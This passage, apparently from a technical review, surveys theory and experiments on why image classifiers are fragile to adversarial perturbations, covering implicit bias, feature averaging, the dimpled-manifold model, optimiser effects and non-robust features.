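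Their experiments suggest that the limit comes from the method of proof. They trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples, which is more than 31,000 in 1,000 dimensions. A single short perturbation still flipped the classification of every example on or within 10% of the margin, and these made up at least 92% of the data. The perturbation's length barely changed when the network's width went from 100 neurons to 8,000.

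The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could only memorise them. A network that has memorised random labels is a poor model of one that has learned to recognise cats. Both the theorem and the experiments also cover robustness only on the training examples.

### Accurate on new examples and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both of these weaknesses by using clustered data. Each input is one of $k$ cluster centres plus random noise. The centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. All inputs in a cluster have the same label, but a class can contain several clusters, as a class of animals might contain cats, dogs and horses.

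They proved that every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point is accurate on new examples from these clusters, provided the number of training examples is at least proportional to the number of clusters, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even when the network has far more parameters than examples, so overfitting does not hurt this accuracy.

The same networks are fragile on new examples. A perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can flip an answer, while another two-layer ReLU network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The perturbation depends on where the clusters are, not on the training sample, the network or the input under attack, so the same perturbation works against two networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters. This explains the kind of transfer that the earlier theorem does not.

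Several other explanations of fragility fail in this setting. Overfitting isn't the cause, since the network is accurate on new data. The geometry of the data doesn't make the errors unavoidable, because the clusters are far apart and a robust classifier exists. A lack of neurons doesn't explain them either, because the result holds at any width.

The theorem's conditions on the data are strict, though. In 3,072 dimensions, they allow up to nine clusters if the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise has a length of about 1, compared with 55 for each centre. If the noise is as long as the centres, the conditions fail for any number of clusters unless the dimension is far higher.

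### Neurons that average their class

In clustered data, the cause of the fragility is fairly easy to see. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that when training starts from very small weights, every neuron with a positive outgoing weight ends up pointing towards the average of all the positive cluster centres. The negative neurons do the same for the negative centres. Apart from a constant factor, the network becomes

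$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big) - \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, and $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the positive and negative clusters.

This network is accurate because an input near any positive centre switches on the positive part and leaves the negative part close to zero. But it doesn't distinguish between clusters of the same class. An attacker can subtract $1/k$ of every positive centre from such an input and add $1/k$ of every negative one. Each of these small changes pushes the output toward the wrong answer, and their combined length is $\sqrt{d/k}$.

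With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and little noise, the averaging network can withstand a perturbation of size about 17.5. No classifier could withstand more than about 39, half the distance between two cluster centres. For $k$ clusters, the best possible robustness is greater than the averaging network's by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/2}$, which is 2.2 for ten clusters and 7 for a hundred.

Averaging also requires only small weights. In the earlier example with 3,072 perpendicular inputs, a single averaging neuron for each class gives the same outputs on the training inputs as the network without thresholds. Using these neurons reduces the smallest possible $\|\theta\|^2$ from 111 to 2.8. Training that favours a large margin relative to the weights therefore favours merging the clusters, even though the labels don't require it.

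Li and colleagues proved their result for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, but the proof requires the dimension of the data to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Ten clusters would need something like ten billion dimensions. They think weaker conditions could suffice. In their simulation, with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, the neurons averaged their classes after 100 steps.

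### What finer labels change

If averaging causes the fragility, training the network on cluster labels should reduce it. Li and colleagues proved that it does. They trained a network to identify each input's cluster, then combined its outputs into the original two classes. Each neuron now pointed towards a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier withstood perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant factor.

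Finer labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also built a network that classifies every cluster correctly and has a very low loss, but still fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Gradient descent doesn't reach this network from small starting weights. So gradient descent is implicitly biased towards a robust network when the labels identify clusters, and towards a fragile one when they identify only classes.

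They found a similar effect on real images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten labels. They tested both on the two-group task, and the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under L2-bounded PGD attacks. The same was true for handwritten digits when the two groups were odd and even.

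But averaging whole classes together can't explain why a standard CIFAR-10 classifier is fragile, because it already trains on all ten labels and still has zero robust accuracy at 8/255. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks also combine many small patterns within a class, such as parts of an object, into one fragile pattern. Their theorems don't cover this, and the experiments with merged classes don't test it.

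### A different activation reverses the result

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and the coarse labels but changed the activation function. In place of $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, each neuron computes

$$\frac{\sigma(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

They call this a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. With $p = 1$ it is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. When $p > 1$, a neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

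This changes how neurons behave early in training. If the starting weights are small, each neuron's weight vector first rotates while staying small, then grows in the direction it has reached. Each training example that activates a neuron pulls its weight vector with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the example and the vector.

Suppose one class has two perpendicular cluster centres and a neuron points in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, slightly closer to the first centre. With an ordinary ReLU, both centres pull equally, for a combined pull of $(1, 1)$, and the neuron turns towards their average. With $p = 2$, the pull is $(0.8, 0.6)$, exactly along the neuron, so it doesn't turn. With $p = 3$, the pull is $(0.64, 0.36)$, which leans further towards the first centre than the neuron does, so the neuron turns towards that centre, as it does for any $p$ above 2.

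In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ReLU neurons learned the two class averages, while neurons with $p = 3$ learned all ten cluster centres. The network with $p = 3$ was much more robust to PGD attacks.

This was partly a conjecture in 2024. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved it for every $p$ above 2. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, no classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations of length $\sqrt2/2$, about 0.71. If the clusters are tight, a pReLU network trained by gradient flow comes close to that limit without training on adversarial examples. On data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, training failed to produce a robust classifier with an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with tanh activation or logistic regression.

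The proof uses squared error instead of the logistic loss, and very small starting weights. It also assumes that no neuron starts almost equally close to two centres, but random starting weights violate this assumption in high dimensions. In experiments, training from random weights still led to the robust classifier, as long as the starting weights were small.

On real data, the benefit was broader than the theory explains. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, higher values of $p$ made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. However, the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the networks must have become more robust in some other way. Robustness also improved when the task was to name the digit, which involves no merged classes.

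In these results, gradient descent leads to fragile networks on clustered data when the activation is a ReLU and the labels are coarse. With a different activation or finer labels, the same algorithm can reach a robust network. Neither gradient-based training nor clustered data is therefore enough on its own to explain the fragility.

### Are the perturbations small enough to matter?

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that the perturbations in the clustered setting are about as strong as the signal, so people would notice them. A classifier's failure is not very surprising if it happens only when an input has moved a good part of the way to another class.

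With few clusters, fooling an averaging network takes a relatively large perturbation. For $k$ clusters, the perturbation is $1/\sqrt k$ times as long as a cluster centre, or 32% with ten clusters. A CIFAR-10 picture of medium brightness has a length of about 28, so the standard L2 budget of 0.5 is less than 2% of its length. An averaging network would need about 3,000 clusters, nearly as many as there are dimensions, to fail at such a small relative distance. The illustration with 3,072 perpendicular inputs comes closest, at about 5%, because it treats every training example as its own cluster.

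Despite this objection, the theorems show that a ReLU network trained on coarse labels is less robust than it could be, by a factor that grows with the number of clusters. But if natural photographs in each class form only a few clusters, this kind of feature averaging is too weak to explain why changes of a few brightness levels fool a network. It could explain such small perturbations only if networks combine thousands of separate patterns.

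Haldar and colleagues expect the maximum-margin bias to make networks more robust to small perturbations. They attribute the fragility to training that stops long before it reaches the maximum margin.

### How far real training is from the limit

The maximum-margin theorem describes the direction of the weights after infinitely long training, and networks can approach that direction extremely slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measured the speed in about the simplest case possible. A ReLU network with two neurons has to separate two points on a line, $-1$ and $+1$. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent does eventually take the boundary there. At step $t$, the boundary is at

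$$x^\star(t) = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so the distance from the best boundary shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If training has run for a thousand steps, the first halving takes a million steps in total and the second takes a trillion.

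In this toy problem, the limit is robust, but real training doesn't reach it. For the nearly perpendicular data of Vardi and colleagues, the limit is fragile, so stopping short of it could in principle make the network more robust. To get close to the limit, they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far lower than anyone needs in practice, so their experiments don't show what happens at an ordinary stopping point. This doubt applies less to the feature-averaging theorem, which holds after a finite number of steps.

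The other difference between practical networks and the ones in these theorems is depth. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the maximum-margin theorem to gradient descent on a broad class of nearly homogeneous deep networks, including some with residual connections (shortcuts between layers, as in ResNets). The result holds once the network separates the training data strongly enough.

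That strengthens the first half of the argument, about where training takes the weights. The second half, which shows that the resulting network is fragile, relies on the formula for a two-layer network, in which each neuron's incoming weights are a direct combination of training examples. In a deep network, this holds only for the first layer. Vardi and colleagues left the extension to deeper networks as an open question. The support for it here is experimental. The four-layer network failed on clustered data, and the ResNet-18 was less robust when it trained on merged classes.

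## Do slow learning directions or the choice of optimiser cause fragility?

Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates a network's weights, can make the network more or less robust while barely changing its clean accuracy. This is evidence that standard training contributes to fragility on real images, not only on the simplified data that theorems assume. The effects are small compared with those of adversarial training, with one exception: a result of about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for perturbations of up to 8/255, which was measured with a weak attack.

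Several explanations concern directions in which natural pictures vary little or not at all. Gradient descent learns from variation in the data, so it learns these directions slowly or never, and an attacker can use them.

### Weights that training never changes

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron $j$'s incoming weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

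$$\nabla_{w_j} L = \sum_i c_{ij}\,x_i$$

The number $c_{ij}$ is zero if the neuron is off at example $i$, and it shrinks as the network's confidence in the right answer for that example grows. Each step changes $w_j$ only by adding multiples of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a subspace, the part of $w_j$ perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value.

The simplest case is a corner pixel that is black (value 0) in every handwritten digit. The weights attached to it have zero gradient, so training doesn't change them. They also have no effect on the network's output for clean digits, so a clean test set can't reveal them. If an attacker brightens the pixel, these weights start to affect the output.

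Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how much this helps an attacker. Suppose that $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are on at a natural input, and that natural inputs leave $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. With the usual random starting weights, the slope of the output in the unused dimensions is very probably at least

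$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

and at most twice that. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the pictures used only those directions and half the neurons were on, the slope would be between 0.48 and 0.96. At that slope, it would take a move of about 5 to 10 to cancel an output of 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence. Inputs in this setting have a length of about 55, so the move is 9% to 19% of the input's length, while the standard L2 budget is less than 2% of a typical picture's. In a network like this, then, untrained weights alone are too weak to explain the smallest perturbations.

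A steep slope doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed one. Let $\hat w_j$ be the untrained part of neuron $j$'s weights and $u_j$ its outgoing weight. For an input with a positive output, the attacker moves along

$$z \;\propto \sum_{j:\,u_j<0}\hat w_j \;-\sum_{j:\,u_j>0}\hat w_j$$

Each neuron that pushes the output down contributes its untrained weights to this sum, so the move raises that neuron's input. The untrained weights of different neurons are random and nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so they hardly interfere with one another. The same direction, or its reverse, works for every natural input, including those not used in training.

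The theorem of Melamed and colleagues places no limit on the number or arrangement of training examples, whereas the maximum-margin theorem of Vardi and colleagues allows only about eight random inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. But Melamed and colleagues require $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which for 3,072 dimensions limits the network to about eight hidden neurons. They attribute this condition to their method of proof.

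### Two remedies and an objection

If random starting weights cause the problem, smaller ones should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that lowering the variance of the starting weights from $1/d$ to about $1/d^2$ cuts the slope in the unused dimensions to at most $1/\sqrt d$. An attacker who uses only those dimensions then has to move an input by a distance comparable to the input's length.

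Weight decay (L2 regularisation) has the same effect more gradually. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, and in the unused dimensions nothing pushes the weights back up. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, shrinking them as much as the first remedy does would take about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

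In one experiment, the researchers trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits that they had first projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks more robust to unrestricted PGD and to attacks confined to the unused dimensions, but made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 dimensions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the projection created the unused dimensions, whereas unaltered photographs vary at least a little in nearly every direction.

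Weight decay of this strength is routine in image classification, and networks trained with it are still fragile. An even bigger problem for the explanation is that untrained weights can't account for adversarial examples that transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random starting weights have unrelated untrained parts, so a perturbation built from one should affect the other no more than random noise would.

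### The dimpled manifold

Many researchers think that natural pictures lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface called the data manifold, although they probably don't lie in a flat subspace. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) attribute attacks that people can't notice to the surface's high codimension, which means that many directions lead off it.

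Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a boundary might come to lie close to such a surface. They trained a network on data resembling red and blue examples scattered across a horizontal sheet floating in a room. The boundary became a second sheet, almost touching the first, with shallow dimples that passed below the red examples and above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the red and blue patches.

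"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly towards the thin sheet on which natural pictures lie, because each correction pushes it towards the examples it misclassifies. It then slowly forms dimples around individual examples. This is easier when the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, because shallow dimples are then enough to give confident answers. An attacker only has to move a picture a short way off the sheet to cross the boundary, and the change looks like noise because it doesn't point towards any other natural picture.

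The two phases are visible in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could measure only the average distance from test pictures to the boundary. This distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but would also fit any other process that brings the boundary close to the data early in training. The average distance also doesn't show whether the boundary runs alongside the manifold, and it was already small before training began.

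Shamir and colleagues also approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and used it to split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the answer by itself. The part along the manifold barely changed the network's scores, though its changes made visual sense. For instance, it turned the grass under a plane blue, which suggested a ship at sea. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes than attacks confined to the perpendicular directions.

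Much of that difference arises because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. If the manifold had 100 dimensions and the network were equally sensitive in all 3,072 input dimensions, a typical gradient would have only about 3% of its squared length along the manifold. An attacker confined to the manifold would then have to move about 5.5 times as far as an unconstrained one. These results are therefore weak evidence that training makes networks especially sensitive in directions perpendicular to the manifold.

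Some adversarial examples stay on the data manifold. In the two-spheres experiment, the errors lay on the data's own surface. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found on-manifold examples in images of fonts, where the manifold was known exactly, and in other images, where generative models approximated it. The on-manifold changes altered a picture's content recognisably, while ordinary adversarial changes looked like noise. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also questions the assumption that examples are adversarial because they leave the manifold.

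The dimpled-manifold model also suggests that training on random noise should help, since most of the noise is perpendicular to the data and should deepen the dimples. But it hardly helped in the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as their main open problem and hope that the manifold's common shape will explain it.

### Why some directions take so long to learn

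If natural pictures vary slightly in a direction, gradient descent does train the weights there, but it can be extremely slow. Take a linear model with two unrelated features, both with an average of zero, and train it with squared error. If feature $j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$ and the step size is $\alpha$, each step multiplies the remaining error in that feature's weight by

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma_j^2$$

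Suppose the coarse feature has a variance of 1 and the fine feature has a variance of 0.0001. The step size has to stay below 2, or the coarse weight overshoots further at every step. With a step size of 0.5, the error in the coarse weight halves at every step, while the error in the fine weight takes about 14,000 steps to halve. The number of steps grows with the ratio of the two variances, and mathematicians call a problem with a large ratio ill-conditioned. If the fine feature doesn't vary, its weight never changes, as with the black corner pixel.

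In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026, first version 2024), Haldar, Xing and colleagues argue that this slowness causes fragility when the coarse features don't fully separate the classes. For example, size alone is enough to tell most birds from insects, but the largest beetles are bigger than the smallest hummingbirds. A network also needs a finer feature, such as the texture of feathers, to classify them all reliably.

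Gradient descent learns size first, and the average loss quickly becomes small because only a few animals overlap in size. If 2% of them do, the remaining loss is roughly $0.02 \times \ln 2$, or 0.014. Training looks finished, but the network has hardly begun to learn texture. Its boundary still depends mostly on size and passes close to the animals near the overlap, so a small change to one of them can flip the answer.

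Haldar and colleagues proved the slow convergence for logistic regression and for two-layer networks without nonlinear activations. In these simple models, an animal far from the overlap would stay hard to misclassify. A standard image classifier is fragile on nearly every picture, so a small overlap in one coarse feature cannot be the full explanation.

### Very long training and second-order methods

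If this explanation is right, robustness should keep improving long after clean accuracy has levelled off, and it should improve faster with a second-order optimiser. Such an optimiser uses the curvature of the loss to take longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions, so that in the ideal case it learns both features at the same rate. Calculating the exact curvature takes too much computation for a large network, so the researchers added an approximation called KFAC to Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

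They trained small convolutional networks on unmodified pictures. In the 2024 version of the paper, the loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but robustness under PGD continued to rise for hundreds more:

| Data | Optimiser and length of training | L-infinity budget | PGD steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC, 1,000 epochs | 0.3 | 38 | about 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Adam with KFAC, 1,000 epochs | 0.3 | 38 | about 40% |
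| CIFAR-10 | Adam, 4,000 epochs | 8/255 | 4 | about 60% |

The usual figures for standard training are 3.5% on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10. The researchers' CIFAR-10 result is higher than the 47.04% they quote for adversarial training. If this result held up, slow convergence would be a leading explanation of fragility, and training for longer would be a simple defence.

There is good reason to doubt the measured gain in robustness. The attack on CIFAR-10 used four PGD steps of 2/255 each, so it could reach the edge of the 8/255 budget only if every step went the same way, which left no extra steps to correct a bad start. Very long training also tends to enlarge a network's scores, which can make PGD fail where AutoAttack succeeds. Because these results come from PGD alone, they don't show how much of the gain would remain under AutoAttack at 8/255.

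The results for batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network during training, don't resolve the doubt. Networks that used it didn't become more robust with longer training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation favours equal margins for all training examples over the largest possible minimum margin. But it might also keep the scores from growing so large, which would remove an illusion of robustness. Their own explanation also implies that batch-normalised networks remain vulnerable even when training has converged, so slow convergence can't be the main reason that ResNets, which use batch normalisation, are fragile.

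Unusual training can produce false robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small network in front of an existing classifier and trained the combination for one epoch or less with a low learning rate. It kept its clean accuracy and resisted two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, but only because the gradients had become uninformative. In the journal version (2025), they put such models into ensembles that respond partly at random. One ensemble containing an adversarially trained classifier scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, but 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble. Passing AutoAttack would therefore be necessary to confirm the long-training result, but not sufficient.

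### One data set, three optimisers, three boundaries

For linear models, mathematicians know exactly how the optimiser affects robustness. Steepest descent algorithms take the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, and they differ in how they measure that length. The L2 norm gives gradient descent. The L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, and the L-infinity norm gives sign gradient descent, which changes all weights by the same amount.

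If a linear model can separate the training data, each optimiser approaches the largest possible margin relative to a norm of the weights that depends on the optimiser. Faghri and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) that the right optimiser therefore guarantees the greatest possible robustness on the training examples, without adversarial training.

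Two training examples are enough to see the effect, a positive one at $(2, 1)$ and a negative one at $(-2, -1)$. Starting from zero weights, the three algorithms end up with different boundaries, and each boundary is the farthest from the examples in a different norm:

| Algorithm | Direction of the weights | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.5 |
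| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | **3** |

An L-infinity attack changes the score in proportion to the L1 norm of the weights, and an L1 attack changes it in proportion to their L-infinity norm. In this example, sign gradient descent, a simplified form of Adam, is the worst of the three optimisers against L-infinity attacks, although one might expect Adam to resist them best.

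In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended part of this result to deep networks with smooth activations, which exclude ReLU. They assumed that the proportions between the weights converge. Under a suitably decaying learning rate, Adam then favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight. Muon, a newer optimiser, favours a large margin relative to the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. Since neither margin is a distance in input space, these results don't predict which optimiser gives the more robust network.

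### Gradient descent against adaptive methods

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of data, with adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp. Adaptive methods divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still change a good deal.

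Khoury analysed a linear problem in which one feature gives the right label and every example also has a few features of its own. With 600 positive and 400 negative examples, the solution found by SGD withstands L-infinity changes of about 0.25. The solution found by adaptive methods withstands only about 0.001, and this figure shrinks towards zero as examples are added. But the adaptive solution also labels every new example positive, so the problem doesn't show that adaptive methods produce accurate but fragile classifiers.

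Khoury's experiments are more relevant. They involved 190 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of them used to choose settings. Non-adaptive optimisers consistently produced more robust networks than adaptive ones did.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp using standard training on seven data sets. They tried a wide range of learning rates for each optimiser, chose the networks with the best validation accuracy, and averaged three runs. Clean accuracy was similar for all three optimisers, but the SGD networks were clearly more robust to random noise and to L2 and L-infinity attacks. Tests on vision transformers and on audio gave similar results.

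While a theorem can establish that an algorithm leads to fragile networks on data of a particular form, experiments like these can show that the algorithm matters on real pictures, because the researchers changed the optimiser and kept the data and architecture the same. They used attacks from Croce and Hein's work, so weak PGD is unlikely to explain the differences. But Ma and colleagues chose the perturbation size separately for each data set, so the advantage of SGD does not mean that networks trained with it survive the usual budget of 8/255.

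To explain the difference, Ma and colleagues split pictures into wave patterns of different frequencies. In natural pictures, most of the energy is in the low frequencies, which describe broad shapes. Removing certain frequencies from the training pictures barely affected clean accuracy, but networks trained with adaptive methods were still sensitive to changes in those frequencies.

The size of the steps may explain why. If the gradient for a weight on a strong pattern is 1 and the gradient for a weight on a faint one is 0.001, gradient descent moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second, while sign gradient descent moves both equally. With sign gradient descent, the faint pattern can end up with a large weight that does little for clean accuracy but that an attacker can exploit. Ma and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with three inputs, in which gradient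 descent led to smaller weights than sign gradient descent. They also estimated how strongly deep networks can magnify a small change to their input, and the estimate was lower for networks trained with SGD.

This account conflicts with the one based on slow convergence. Haldar and colleagues want training to learn faint directions faster, yet adaptive methods, which speed up weights with small gradients, make networks more fragile. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because adaptive methods rescale individual weights and don't follow the curvature of the loss as closely as KFAC does. Learning a faint direction faster could also help when the direction contains real information about the class, as texture does for birds and insects, and hurt otherwise.

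### Does the optimiser still matter under adversarial training?

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser can matter more when models are trained against adversarial perturbations. In one simulation with linear models, gradient descent and coordinate descent did about equally well on new data without perturbations. When the researchers trained and tested the models on L-infinity perturbations, gradient descent had a much larger gap between robust accuracy on training data and on new data. Coordinate descent's bias matches this type of perturbation, as in the example with two points. However, gradient descent's L2 bias can be better when each input has only a few non-zero features but most features affect the label. In deep networks, the researchers found evidence that the choice of algorithm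 matters more as the perturbations grow.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared SGD, Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction it affects. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer ResNet adversarially trained at 8/255, both at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on a validation set and after all 100 epochs:

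| Optimiser | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Clean, last epoch | Robust, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 82.37% | 41.73% |
| Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 85.74% | 43.68% |
| AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 69.22% | 38.63% |

SGD gave higher robust accuracy than Muon at its best checkpoint, but Muon lost almost none of its robustness by the end of training. AdamW had the lowest robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was also about 13 points lower, so the network may have been poorly trained. On a larger convolutional network, Muon was most robust to a combination of attack types, while SGD did better on vision transformers and on ImageNet.

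Yan and colleagues proved that Muon with weight decay limits how much each layer can stretch its input. With their decay strength of 0.0005, the limit is a factor of about 2,000 per layer, whereas Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits of 2.75 to 11 for the layers of AlexNet. So Yan and colleagues don't present their limit as a tight guarantee of robustness.

At their best checkpoints, SGD and AdamW differed by about 6 percentage points in robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes a much larger difference, since a network with standard training has almost no robust accuracy at this budget.

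## Do networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data?

Networks rely at least partly on real but fragile patterns in the data. The best evidence is an experiment in which a network learned to recognise clean photographs after training only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled. Only an adversarial perturbation linked each picture to its label, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures with that label. Researchers still disagree about how much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples these patterns explain.

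In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reported an experiment supporting the claim that standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile. A person recognises a cat by its ears and tail, but training rewards a network just as much for using a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

### What makes a pattern fragile

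A feature, in their definition, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

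A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. For example, a feature might measure where a picture lies along one direction in pixel space, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of pictures along that direction. An attacker who can change the picture by up to $\epsilon$ in L2 norm can shift this feature by $\epsilon/\sigma$, which lowers its agreement with the label from $\rho$ to $\rho - \epsilon/\sigma$. If $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.5, the feature is robust only if $\sigma$ is above 1. A feature is therefore fragile when pictures vary little along its direction, even if it predicts the label well.

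A small example shows why training would use a fragile pattern. Suppose a coarse measurement averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A fine measurement averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow bell curves and vary independently within each class, each gives the right label 84% of the time. The best classifier uses both and is right 92% of the time, but it gives the fine measurement ten times as much weight. The average picture in each class is only 0.2 from this classifier's boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the coarse measurement alone.

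Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem. A small step in a low-variance direction counts as a large change for the best classifier, but the attacker's norm weighs all directions equally. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

### Taking the fragile patterns out of the data

If fragile patterns cause the weakness, standard training on pictures without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the patterns in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

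1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and treated the activations of its last hidden layer as the features it uses.
2. For each training picture, they took another training picture at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the first. Any other patterns left in it came from a random picture, so they didn't predict the label.
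3. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label and trained a new network on the resulting collection with standard training.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They tested every network on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
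| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from zero to about 22% at the standard budget. This is evidence that the data matter, but adversarial training achieved more than three times that accuracy.

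Stronger attacks reduce the figure only a little. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) and measured 18.93% under AutoAttack at the same L2 budget. The benefit was smaller against L-infinity changes, where one of their classifiers had a robust accuracy of 12.37% at 4/255, half the usual budget.

### Learning from the wrong labels

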